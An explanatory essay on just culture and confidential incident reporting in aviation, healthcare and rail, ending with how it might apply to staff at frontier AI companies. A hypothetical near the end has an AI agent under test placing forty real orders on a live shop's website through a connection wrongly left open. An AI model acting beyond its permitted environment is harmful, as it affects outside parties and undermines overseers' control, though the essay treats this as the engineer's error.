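# Just culture in aviation and healthcare as a model for AI incident reporting

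## What is a just culture, and who decides which mistakes are forgiven?

In a just culture, people can report their honest errors without punishment, but reckless or malicious acts still bring sanctions. The idea developed first in aviation and later in healthcare, where a small mistake can kill. It applies to incidents that caused harm and to near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. It matters most for near misses because they leave no wreckage or injured patient, so an organisation usually learns of one only if someone who was there reports it. That person is typically admitting their own error, whereas a whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger caused by others. Some writers on AI governance now propose a just culture for companies that build advanced AI systems.

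People who expect to be punished for a mistake keep quiet about it. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, cites an estimate by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health that hospital reporting systems pick up only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Staff often report only what they cannot conceal. The simplest remedy would be a no-blame culture, which punishes no unsafe act, whatever its cause. Such a policy becomes hard to defend when a surgeon operates drunk, because neither his colleagues nor his patients would think it fair to excuse him.

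The standard answer to this problem comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, Reason (1997) called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". He divided a safety culture into four parts. In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their errors and near misses. A just culture gives them reason to trust that they can do so. In a flexible culture, control passes from the hierarchy to the experts on the spot when work becomes fast or dangerous, and returns afterwards. In a learning culture, people are willing and able to draw the right conclusions from the reports and act on them.

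Reporting depends on people trusting that they will be treated justly. Reason says that extra work, doubt that managers will do anything, and a natural wish to forget the episode all discourage people from reporting, but he considers lack of trust and fear of reprisals more important. Trust is also easy to lose. Two practitioners he relies on, Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, warned that disciplining even one person over a report could stop useful reports from coming in. So an organisation that wants reports has to decide openly and in advance how it will treat the people who file them.

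### Reason's decision tree

Reason separates the few culpable acts from the rest by asking a series of questions about the person's state of mind and circumstances. Most accidents involve several unsafe acts by several people, so he applies the questions to each act separately. He rejects the approach of the English judge Lord Denning, who ruled in 1978 that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard is enough to justify dismissal. Reason argues that every pilot and control-room operator is fallible, so by Denning's reasoning all of them should eventually lose their jobs.

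1. Did the person intend the act, and did they intend its consequences? Two yeses point to sabotage or something like it, which is probably a matter for the courts. If the act itself was unintended it was a slip or a lapse. If the person meant the act but not the result, it was a mistake or a violation. All of these go on to the next question.

2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, Reason asks whether a medical condition explains it. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an altitude and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little over 200 feet above the ground, and the captain saved the aircraft. The co-pilot had been dosing himself for a tapeworm with a drug that causes drowsiness. Reason files this under substance abuse "with mitigation", less blameworthy than drinking for pleasure.

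3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking a good procedure is a possible reckless violation. Breaking one that nobody could follow and still get the job done is a "system-induced" violation, and the fault lies mostly with whoever wrote the procedure. With a slip, the question is what the person was doing when it happened.

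4. Does the person pass the substitution test? The test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, replaces the individual with somebody of comparable qualifications and experience and asks whether that person would probably have acted the same way. Reason would put the question to a "jury" of peers.

5. If the person fails the test, were there deficiencies in their training, selection or experience? The technician whose wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would fail, because he had largely taught himself and had picked up bad habits. The inquiry found a hard-working man whom nobody had trained or supervised properly. Reason counts his act as a largely blameless, system-induced error. Without such deficiencies, the verdict is a possible negligent error.

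6. If the person passes, do they have a history of unsafe acts? A yes does not make this act any more culpable. It suggests retraining, or a different job.

Reason treats only malevolent damage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs as wholly unacceptable. For a grey area of substance cases with mitigating circumstances, violations and possibly negligent errors, he asks only for careful judgement. He considers the remaining unsafe acts blameless and estimates, from experience rather than a count, that they make up "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of the total. In a foreword to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he reported general indications from aviation organisations that they judged about 10 per cent of contributing actions culpable. The two figures agree, but the second records how organisations classified acts and cannot show that they classified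 them correctly.

Reason's case for punishing the remaining few rests on the effect on other staff. People on the front line know who habitually bends the rules, and watching them get away with it damages morale and makes the disciplinary system look foolish. A reckless worker's colleagues are also the people he is most likely to hurt, so dismissing him makes them safer. And openly punishing a few people shows everyone else where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Deterrence is a weak reason by Reason's own account, because delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment, and any punishment that waits for an investigation is delayed.

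The tree works well on the kind of case it was built for. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) describes an anaesthetist whose drawer held two vials side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One contained a paralysing drug and the other the drug that reverses it. He gave the paralysing drug correctly at the start of the operation. Towards the end he reached for the reversal drug, took the wrong vial and gave the patient more of the paralytic. The patient was not harmed. When he raised it with his colleagues, he learned that the same thing had happened to them and that they were all well aware of the danger, but none had spoken out.

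He did not intend to give the paralytic, so this was a slip. There is no drug use or broken procedure in the account, although an investigator might want to know whether he read the label. His colleagues had made the same error, so he passes the substitution test. Unless he has a record of such slips, his case is classed as "blameless error".

That result, however, depends on how the question is worded. Johnston originally asks whether a replacement would be likely to have behaved differently. Most anaesthetists in his position that day would presumably have picked the right vial, since slips are occasional even when the packaging makes them more likely. Read literally, then, he fails this test, and if his training was sound, his error is possibly negligent. When Reason walks through the tree, he asks instead whether a comparable colleague could make the same error or has already made it.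 Under this looser version, the anaesthetist is cleared at once. The looser wording is surely better for slips, but somebody has to choose it.

### Marx's version for hospitals

David Marx, an engineer who later trained as a lawyer, brought the idea to American hospitals. His 2001 primer used four labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By 2007, when the US government patient-safety site PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had reduced them to three behaviours. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, gives a response to each.

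| Behaviour | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended failure to do the right thing | Transposing two digits of a dose | Console the person, redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person no longer sees, or wrongly thinks justified | Scanning one container's barcode several times instead of scanning each container | Coach the person, remove the reasons for the shortcut |
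| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Operating under the influence of alcohol | Discipline, up to dismissal |

Marx added the middle category, at-risk behaviour, and he thinks it accounts for most of the danger. He says nurse managers name it as the biggest contributor to harm, ahead of both error and recklessness. Shortcuts save time and rarely go wrong, so experienced staff gradually start taking them and stop noticing that they do.

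Marx also insists on judging the choice and ignoring the outcome. Two cases in his primer show how counterintuitive this is. In the first, a hospital phlebotomist drawing blood early in the morning wants to turn the lights off quickly for an irritated patient. She knows she must label the tubes at the bedside but labels them at the nurses' station, where she picks up someone else's tube by mistake and labels it too. The patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. In the second, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor avoids asking for a required second check and forges an absent colleague's initials. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Marx considers the technologist the reckless one. He also asks what the phlebotomist would have told investigators if she had expected discipline for breaking the rule. She might have said that she had followed every rule and had no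 idea how the mix-up happened.

Reason's tree is harder on her. She knowingly broke a procedure that was available and apparently workable, so her error falls under "possible reckless violation". ECRI's guide rejects that inference because recklessness depends on whether a person disregarded a *risk* they recognised, and most people who knowingly break a rule have not done that. Both schemes are called just culture, but a hospital's choice between them could decide whether she gets a conversation or a disciplinary hearing.

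Marx told the interviewer that the local culture ultimately decides what is reckless. Everybody would think a doctor reckless for walking into an operating theatre without scrubbing. On ward rounds, he says, the same doctor probably cleans his hands about half as often as the standards require, and nobody objects because the local culture has accepted it. A hospital can declare it reckless to skip the "time out", the pause to confirm the patient and the procedure before surgery, but if it then fails to act on breaches, skipping it goes back to being merely at-risk behaviour.

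### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown for an airline, starts from that admission and goes much further. He sees culpability as a judgement that people make afterwards, in a particular language and often with interests of their own, rather than a property of the act that an investigator can find. Guidance that promises to clearly "draw the line" therefore omits the important question of who gets to draw it.

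He makes the point by going through Reason's questions. Answering the question about intention requires deciding what intent is, how to prove it and whose expertise counts. Asking about violations assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong, yet people doing real work constantly have to adapt written procedures, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one they should have followed. Training that looks deficient from one angle may be normal, or even above the industry standard, from another. Legal definitions do not solve the problem, because to call conduct negligent one must first decide what is normal, prudent and reasonably skilful, and each of those judgements is also disputed.

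Dekker's most persuasive example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three of his patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker lists other ways to describe the same deaths: poor arrangements for doctors moving between countries, no regular checks of surgical skills like those pilots undergo, and a hospital that lacked quality control and gave the surgeon medical students when he needed junior doctors. Each description leads to a different remedy. Calling the deaths a crime leads to punishment, but the hospital may carry on as before.

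This argument is a reason to examine who makes the judgements. It does not show that all judgements are equally good just because they depend on context, and Dekker accepts that organisations must make them. A European directive of 2003 barred states from taking legal proceedings against people who report aviation incidents, except in cases of gross negligence, but the state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence. Dekker considers ways to involve people who know the work, such as a prosecutor based inside the aviation regulator or a profession's own disciplinary board. He finds a weakness in each, because the regulator may have contributed to the incident and the profession may sacrifice a member to keep outsiders away.

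Power also matters within hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker cites research by Terry von Thaden in which doctors typically found the results of just-culture procedures just, while nurses typically found them unjust. He recommends panels that include different ranks, with a theatre nurse among those who judge a surgeon. He was already critical of advice to sort behaviour into error, at-risk and reckless. *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012), a review of the second edition of Dekker's book, quotes him calling this advice "really quite useless" because somebody must still do the sorting.

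### From blame to repair

Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that a blame-free system can still hold people accountable, which addresses the fear that nobody will answer for anything if nobody can be trusted to draw the line. He uses "account" to mean both a debt that a person settles and a story that a person tells while others listen. Blame produces fewer accounts of the second kind. The anaesthetists with the yellow vials had a great deal to tell but stayed silent, and Dekker suggests they may not have felt able to influence the conditions they worked in. Accountability in his sense would mean getting them to describe the drawer and then making somebody responsible for changing it. Under Reason's tree, the anaesthetist is blameless and the drawer is not addressed, though Reason would expect his learning culture to deal with it.

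Dekker later developed this into a contrast between two kinds of just culture, set out in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the opening chapter of his book's third edition (2016). In a retributive just culture, people ask which rule was broken, who broke it, how bad the breach was and what that person deserves. In a restorative one, they ask who was hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to meet those needs. The people hurt include the practitioner. In the 2013 interview, Dekker recalled parents who had lost a baby in a forceps delivery and asked what the hospital was doing for the obstetrician, who they thought must be in a bad way. He counts Marx's scheme as retributive, in "shades", because it still matches the consequence to the degree of wrongdoing.

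The 2016 chapter allows that an organisation might mix the two approaches, but the emphasis has since shifted. The fourth edition, Dekker's *Restorative Just Culture* (2025), drops the old title and includes a chapter on the limits of "flowchart just cultures and disciplinary action". Official training now covers the contrast too. *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, a set of workshop slides from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, teaches forward-looking accountability and support for the staff involved. In a hostile blog post, *Is Restorative Justice a Panacea For Under Reporting?*, Long complains that restorative practice demands sacrifices from the people who were harmed, and that asking "what" went wrong instead of "who" lets executives avoid accountability. The second complaint is partly mistaken, since asking who is obliged to repair the harm can lead straight to an executive,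 but the first is harder to dismiss.

### The case for a line

Reason's side has a good reply, which is that people need to know in advance how their conduct will be judged. A nurse deciding whether to report an error has to predict what will happen to her. Telling her that culpability is socially constructed doesn't help her do that, and a well-chosen panel reassures her only partly if she can't guess what it will decide. Patients and passengers also want to know beforehand that some conduct will end a career. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, still defines just culture partly by the organisation's ability to draw a clear line. Dekker himself advises employers to make very clear what can happen after an incident, because uncertainty makes people withhold information.

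Reason had also conceded more than the criticism suggests. In his decision tree, a jury of peers already answers the hardest questions, and in the 2004 foreword he wrote of *negotiating* the line and settling the grey area case by case. He and his critic disagree less about who should judge than their different terms imply.

They disagree much more about people who refuse to follow safety rules. Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Dekker in 2013, asked about the surgeon who does not believe in checklists and the doctor who "forgets" to wash his hands. Dekker said he would consider punishment once he was "completely, exhaustively convinced" that every reasonable system explanation had been ruled out. Wachter pointed out that staff could then excuse themselves indefinitely, since no system is ever perfect, and Dekker turned to how medical schools breed such attitudes. Medical schools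 may well be the right place to look, but changing them doesn't settle what to do about a surgeon who is operating next week. No hospital can meet Dekker's standard of proof, so adopting it would come very close to the no-blame culture that Reason rejected.

*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour apart. The study showed short videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain, mostly health professionals, with a smaller group of patient representatives, journalists and others. Participants' classifications matched the researchers' in 48.4 per cent of 2,610 judgements, compared with about a third expected from guessing. They matched 67.4 per cent of the time for reckless behaviour and 46.0 per cent for at-risk behaviour.

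These numbers give some support to both Reason and Dekker. Agreement was highest at the extreme, where Reason put his firm line, and poor in the middle, where Dekker says there is no line to find. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately chose behaviours near the boundaries, and their reference answers were themselves a consensus among people. Among groups that watched the same videos, a participant's group did not predict agreement with the reference answers once the researchers adjusted for differences between the videos. This result is awkward for Dekker's remedy, because if disagreement runs through every group in this way, a panel drawn from all ranks may be fairer than a panel of managers without being more predictable.

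So staff know least about how they will be judged in the middle category, which Marx considers the most dangerous. A nurse who skipped a check on a short-staffed ward has to decide whether to report it without knowing how her case will be treated. Reason would say it may be grey, Marx that she probably needs coaching, and Dekker that it depends on who is deciding.

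## What happened when aviation and healthcare stopped punishing honest mistakes?

An American pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can predict how she will be treated much better than that nurse can. She can file a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary and confidential scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has published the conditions under which it will waive its penalties for people who file. Reports have usually increased where organisations have offered staff this kind of protection. There is less evidence that anyone then fixed more hazards, and even less that accidents fell.

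### One report's path through ASRS

ASRS grew out of a crash that a shared report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and decided that people would report more if the reports went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA began receiving them in April 1976.

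Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and strays from her assigned altitude. She reports it on an online or paper form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to federal accident investigators and the FAA, and in either case her name stays attached. If it reveals an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and alert whoever can correct it.

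An analyst may also telephone the pilot to clarify her report. The call has to come early because NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. After a final check, the analysts put a de-identified version in a public database and destroy the original. De-identification removes anything that could reveal who filed the report. In a national scheme, according to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, that includes the date, time, flight number and airline as well as the names. *Callback*, a monthly newsletter, also publishes excerpts from some reports so that other pilots can learn from the mistakes.

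When NASA destroys the original report, it protects the pilot from litigants as well as the regulator, because a court cannot obtain a name that NASA no longer holds. Global Aviation Information Network describes two American crash cases in which judges reached opposite conclusions about whether litigants could see confidential safety information.

The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or to use them in enforcement, but it may hear about the altitude error from somebody else. The pilot then produces her receipt. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, the agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

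- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

The older circular that Reason quoted started the ten-day reporting period at the violation, which was hard on a pilot who only learned of it later.

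These conditions settle in advance much of what Reason's decision tree leaves to judgement, although someone still has to decide what counts as inadvertent. They also depart from Marx's principle of ignoring the outcome, because a pilot who misreads a chart can claim the waiver if she misses the mountain but not if she hits something. NASA tells pilots not to send reports of such accidents to ASRS. The circular also offers no protection against action by her airline.

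### What makes people file

Reason studied ASRS and British Airways' internal scheme and identified five factors that determine the number and quality of reports. Three build trust: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality or de-identification, and separation of the people who collect reports from those who can punish. The other two make reporting seem worth the effort: quick, useful and intelligible feedback to staff, and an easy way to report.

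Support for separating learning from accountability extends well beyond aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems meant to serve both purposes are rare. A regulator that also issues fines will tend to receive fewer candid reports.

Trust was harder for British Airways to earn because, as an employer, it could dismiss the people it asked to report. It required flight crew to report safety-related events under their own names. In return, it promised to consider discipline only when someone had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken, which is close to the substitution test. If reports were fully anonymous, which might look safer for the crew, analysts could not ask follow-up questions and some managers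 would dismiss the reports as the work of troublemakers.

The airline also learned that a short form can be hard to fill in. In 1992 it added a confidential questionnaire about human factors, made up largely of yes-or-no questions. Some pilots complained of its negative tone, and many did not understand the technical difference between a slip and a mistake. In 1995 the airline switched to open questions in plain language and left the classifying to about a dozen volunteer analysts drawn from the flight crews. The answers became more reliable, but the analysts had much more work to do.

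### More reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and by April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Much of the growth comes from reports that airlines forward from their own internal schemes, so it may not all reflect growing candour. In its *Supporting Statement*, a filing from 2025, NASA expected roughly 126,000 ASRS reports in a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100. People would send the other 18,900 or so to NASA themselves, fewer than the roughly 30,000 reports ASRS received in 1995. Some pilots who would once have written to NASA presumably now reach it through their employers.

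The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show a collapse in trust.

Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents after a new law protected them from punishment. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained on prime-time television what kept members from reporting, and politicians took up the matter. A law proposed in 2002 gave controllers immunity if they reported within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Global Aviation Information Network gives 980 reports for the first year, against 15 the year before. However, it also gives 15 as the earlier year's figure for losses of separation alone, the cases in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of those rose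 to between 40 and 50 under the new system, which is still about a threefold increase. The law also made it an offence not to report, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from immunity and how much from compulsion.

New Zealand's regulator tried to win the same trust without new legislation. For four years it used just-culture principles to decide when to act on a report, aiming to act only if the conduct was reckless or worse. It came to believe that many people in aviation were still hesitant to report because the Civil Aviation Act still penalised mere carelessness. European law has moved towards firmer guarantees. Regulation 376/2014 replaced the 2003 directive and made just culture part of the law on aviation reporting.

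Prosecution can undo this work. Dekker, citing Bert Ruitenberg, says incident reports fell by 50 per cent after Dutch air traffic controllers faced charges over a near miss. Ruitenberg worked with the international controllers' federation, whose members had an obvious interest in avoiding prosecution, and Dekker gives neither the number of reports nor the period. A fall in reporting is still believable. In *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), someone with over 30 years in air traffic control recalls colleagues hiding incidents in the early 1990s. The law required employers to keep radar and voice tapes for 30 days, so controllers who had a serious incident kept quiet until the 30 days were up, which people called being in the "30-day club".

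Reporting protections don't help staff whose employers don't take part. NASA also processes reports for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), a scheme for American railway workers. GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined by August 2022. The railroads that had not joined employed about 77 per cent of the eligible workers. Some of these railroads told the auditors that they already had similar systems, and some had doubts about the scheme's confidentiality.

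The largest freight railroads promised to join in March 2023, weeks after the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio. Norfolk Southern started a pilot, but BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, says the others broke their promise and still discipline workers who report safety violations. Railway Age's *AAR* quotes the industry's position that all the large freight railroads have long run confidential programmes of their own. Those programmes will work, according to Reason's third factor, only if staff believe the people who read the reports are independent of the managers who run the trains.

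### Hospitals and laboratories

Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, for which nobody is blamed. Leape estimated that 2 to 3 per cent of major errors in hospitals are reported. The comparison is unfair in several ways, not least because bird strikes often leave visible damage, but blame surely explains part of the difference.

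Some nurses have faced prosecution as well as the loss of their jobs. Dekker describes three nurses in Denver who gave a newborn penicillin by the wrong route in 1998. The baby died, and prosecutors charged the nurses with criminally negligent homicide. In 2006 a Wisconsin nurse accidentally gave a 16-year-old in labour an epidural painkiller instead of penicillin, and the girl died. The nurse lost her job and faced up to six years in prison. Dekker argues that such threats deter people from reporting errors but do not deter the errors themselves. He is plainly right that threats do not deter slips, since nobody chooses to make one. For the claim that they deter reporting, he relies on other researchers and gives no count of hospital reports before and after these cases. Terms like those of the FAA's waiver would not have protected these nurses, because a patient died in each case.

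*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* found the same fear in a related field, where people usually risk a scolding. It draws on interviews with 15 people who work with infectious agents and five aviation workers. Only two of the 15 said their organisation encouraged reporting. Twelve had a reporting system but used it only for serious incidents, and one had no system. They feared blame and looking clumsy, and they disliked the paperwork and the new rules that often followed a report.

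One interviewee described a colleague who took HIV samples out of a liquid nitrogen tank without safety goggles. The vials burst and some drops went into the colleague's eyes. The colleague was afraid of being scolded and told the supervisor only after a lot of persuasion. In another laboratory, senior staff taught newcomers to estimate the liquid in centrifuge tubes by eye instead of weighing them. When the centrifuge exploded, the laboratory blamed the last person who had used it. That person would easily have passed the substitution test, since nobody there was weighing the tubes.

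All five aviation workers interviewed said that the law requires a just culture in their industry and that it took 15 to 20 years to establish. A single team may move faster. One laboratory supervisor who encouraged reports said that staff needed two or three years to stop seeing them as negative. The author recruited all the interviewees from a personal network, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The interviews also concern willingness to report rather than infections avoided.

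### From reports to repairs

A report helps only if someone acts on it, and ASRS cannot require anyone to act. It had issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, roughly one for every 280 reports. Some clearly led to fixes. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport replied that the area met the standards but it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in a way that conflicted with a second chart. Reason reports that 65 per cent of alerts and notices drew a response in 1994, though a response can be an explanation rather than a fix.

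The rail scheme goes further than ASRS by having teams at each railroad analyse reports and propose corrections. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) classifies 43.5 per cent of the resulting actions as administrative or organisational, 27.2 per cent as symbolic, such as signs and warnings, and 13.8 per cent as aimed at behaviour. Only 15.5 per cent were engineering changes, which can remove a hazard without relying on workers to remember something. The evaluation also found that railroads had trouble carrying out and tracking their corrections.

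Lessons also spread poorly between companies. GAO found in 2022 that the rail regulator and NASA shared success stories mainly with railroads already in the scheme. This was a milder version of the gap that the TWA crash had exposed. The two agencies have since put the newsletters online and begun publishing examples of corrections.

The FAA asks airlines to learn from reports, but the agency itself seems better at hearing about problems than at learning from them. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of the FAA's aviation-safety staff. FAA officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, but that the agency needed to get better at sharing lessons and using them to improve its oversight. Only 37 per cent of staff replied, and people who are afraid to speak up may also be reluctant to fill in a survey, so the finding about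 speaking up is less certain than the one about learning.

### Fewer accidents

Flying has become safer over the same period. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* gives a rate of one accident per 456,000 flights a decade ago and a recent five-year average of one per 810,000, and it counts reporting among the most important reasons. But aircraft, navigation and training have also changed, and ASRS reports contributed to some of those changes. NASA says they contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. There is no comparable aviation system without reporting to compare against, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

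Between 1990 and 1995, the rate at which British Airways crews filed safety reports more than trebled. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports that the airline put in its two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds. This fall is more encouraging than the rise in reporting, because crews who are more willing to report would normally report more serious incidents too. However, the airline graded the risks itself, and Reason gives no figures from a similar airline for comparison.

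On the railways, SMART Union says the regulator found a significant reduction in derailments across four early pilots of the close-call scheme. The Federal Railroad Administration designed those pilots so that workers, managers and the regulator analysed reports together and the railroads then made corrections. If derailments fell, the joint problem-solving may have contributed as much as the promise not to punish. The newest evaluation, which the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) sponsored at one large railroad, aimed to improve how the pilot runs rather than measure its effect on accidents.

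The clearest negative result comes from a Swedish study, cited by Reason, that dealt mostly with injuries to individual workers. When employers introduced incident reporting, workers suggested more remedies, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, participants learned to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries then became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents remained as frequent. Reason concludes that people need a clear idea of what counts as an incident. He does not say how many of the workers' suggestions employers carried out.

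## Would it work for staff inside an AI company?

ASRS and similar schemes mainly protect people who report their own mistakes. Public debate about staff at AI companies has mostly concerned whistleblowers, who usually report on their employer. People who admit an error need a promise that their employer won't punish them for it, while whistleblowers, who may have done nothing wrong, need protection from retaliation and somewhere outside the company to go if managers ignore their warning.

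A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs both whistleblower law and a just culture. If an engineer misconfigures a test and reports it, whistleblower law does little for her, because her employer can truthfully say that it disciplined her for the misconfiguration and not for the report. But a just culture is little help to a researcher who thinks the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model, because the people who run it answer to the chief executive.

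### An engineer leaves a connection open

In a hypothetical case, an engineer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent has to order office supplies from a mock shop. The test environment is supposed to have no internet connection, but it does, and the agent places forty orders on a real shop's website before anybody stops the run. The shop assumes the orders are a prank and cancels them.

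In the mildest version, the engineer meant to close the connection and believed she had, but she changed the wrong one of two settings with nearly the same name. Under Reason's decision tree, this is a slip, with no drugs and no knowing breach of a procedure. Anyone who has seen the two settings would say a comparable engineer could have done the same. She is blameless unless she has a history of such slips, and the company should rename the settings or make "closed" the default.

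The company might learn of the orders without her report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, that an automated monitor reviews the full history of its standard internal coding agents' work and raises alerts. So staff reports may matter less for detecting incidents than they do in a hospital. But the company can't learn from a log of the agent's actions why the engineer thought the connection was closed.

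Now suppose the rules require a second engineer to check the connection before every run. The check takes half a day, a launch is three weeks off, and the whole team has been skipping it since spring. If nobody could do the check and still meet the launch date, Reason would call this a system-induced violation and put most of the fault on whoever wrote the procedure. If the check was a nuisance but feasible, an engineer who skipped it is a possible reckless violator, even though all her colleagues did the same, because that question comes before the substitution test in Reason's decision tree. Marx would probably call it at-risk behaviour and coach the team. The manager who set the launch date is likely to have the most say in deciding whether the check was workable, and he has an interest in finding that it was.

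In the worst version, she noticed the open connection a week earlier. Fixing it would have delayed the launch, so she carried on and altered the test record to show a closed environment. Reason judges each act separately. Running the test may have been a reckless violation, because she knew the rule and could have followed it. Falsifying the record was deliberate, and no just culture should protect it. Marx took the same view of the technologist who forged a colleague's initials.

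But suppose her manager also knew, and told her to keep quiet until after the launch. Her report would admit what she did and accuse the person who would normally help decide her punishment. She would need some leniency for her own part and protection against his retaliation. If the company offered only one, she would probably say nothing.

### Who would judge her

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives managers a part in the decision. An investigator establishes the facts, discusses the findings with departments such as HR, and then reports to the "appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The company checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, which ought to exclude a manager whom the report accuses. The check seems less likely to exclude the manager in the shortcut version, because nobody has accused him, even though he needed the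 product to ship.

Commercial pressure also affects a staff member's superiors. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the technology race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays a report by Axios. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that can hear staff concerns. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

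Reason's jury of peers would help judge the shortcut, because engineers from other teams would know whether a half-day check is realistic. But those engineers may well hold shares in the company, so some of the jury should come from outside it. NASA could be neutral about pilots because it neither employed nor licensed them, but there is no obvious equivalent for staff at AI companies.

### What developers promise their staff

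*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such policies, has some stake in the result because it had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version.

OpenAI's staff can report suspected misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, HR or legal teams, or to an anonymous Integrity Line. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can still ask that person questions through the line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two working days and, barring exceptional circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It forbids retaliation, and staff may go to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company.

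A concern about the safety of a model gets a lighter process. The policy encourages staff to raise it in ordinary discussion and lets them escalate it if that fails. The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. It would do little to help a researcher who thinks the right people were fully informed and still made a terrible decision.

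The policy's main text mentions neither just culture nor blameless review, the practice of reconstructing a failure without looking for someone to punish. The closest it comes is listing a breach of OpenAI's own AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional. That condition would clear the engineer's slip, though not obviously the shortcut. But the policy also lists breaches of security policies, whether or not they were intentional, and an open internet connection could be described as either kind of breach. This illustrates Dekker's point that much depends on how an act is described.

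The promise against retaliation protects people who raise a concern in good faith, but it does not explicitly protect an employee from discipline for an error she reports herself. Under the policy, retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management", so she would find it hard to challenge a poor appraisal after reporting her error. Her team may hold blameless reviews informally, as many software teams do after an outage, but she can't count on that when her job is at stake.

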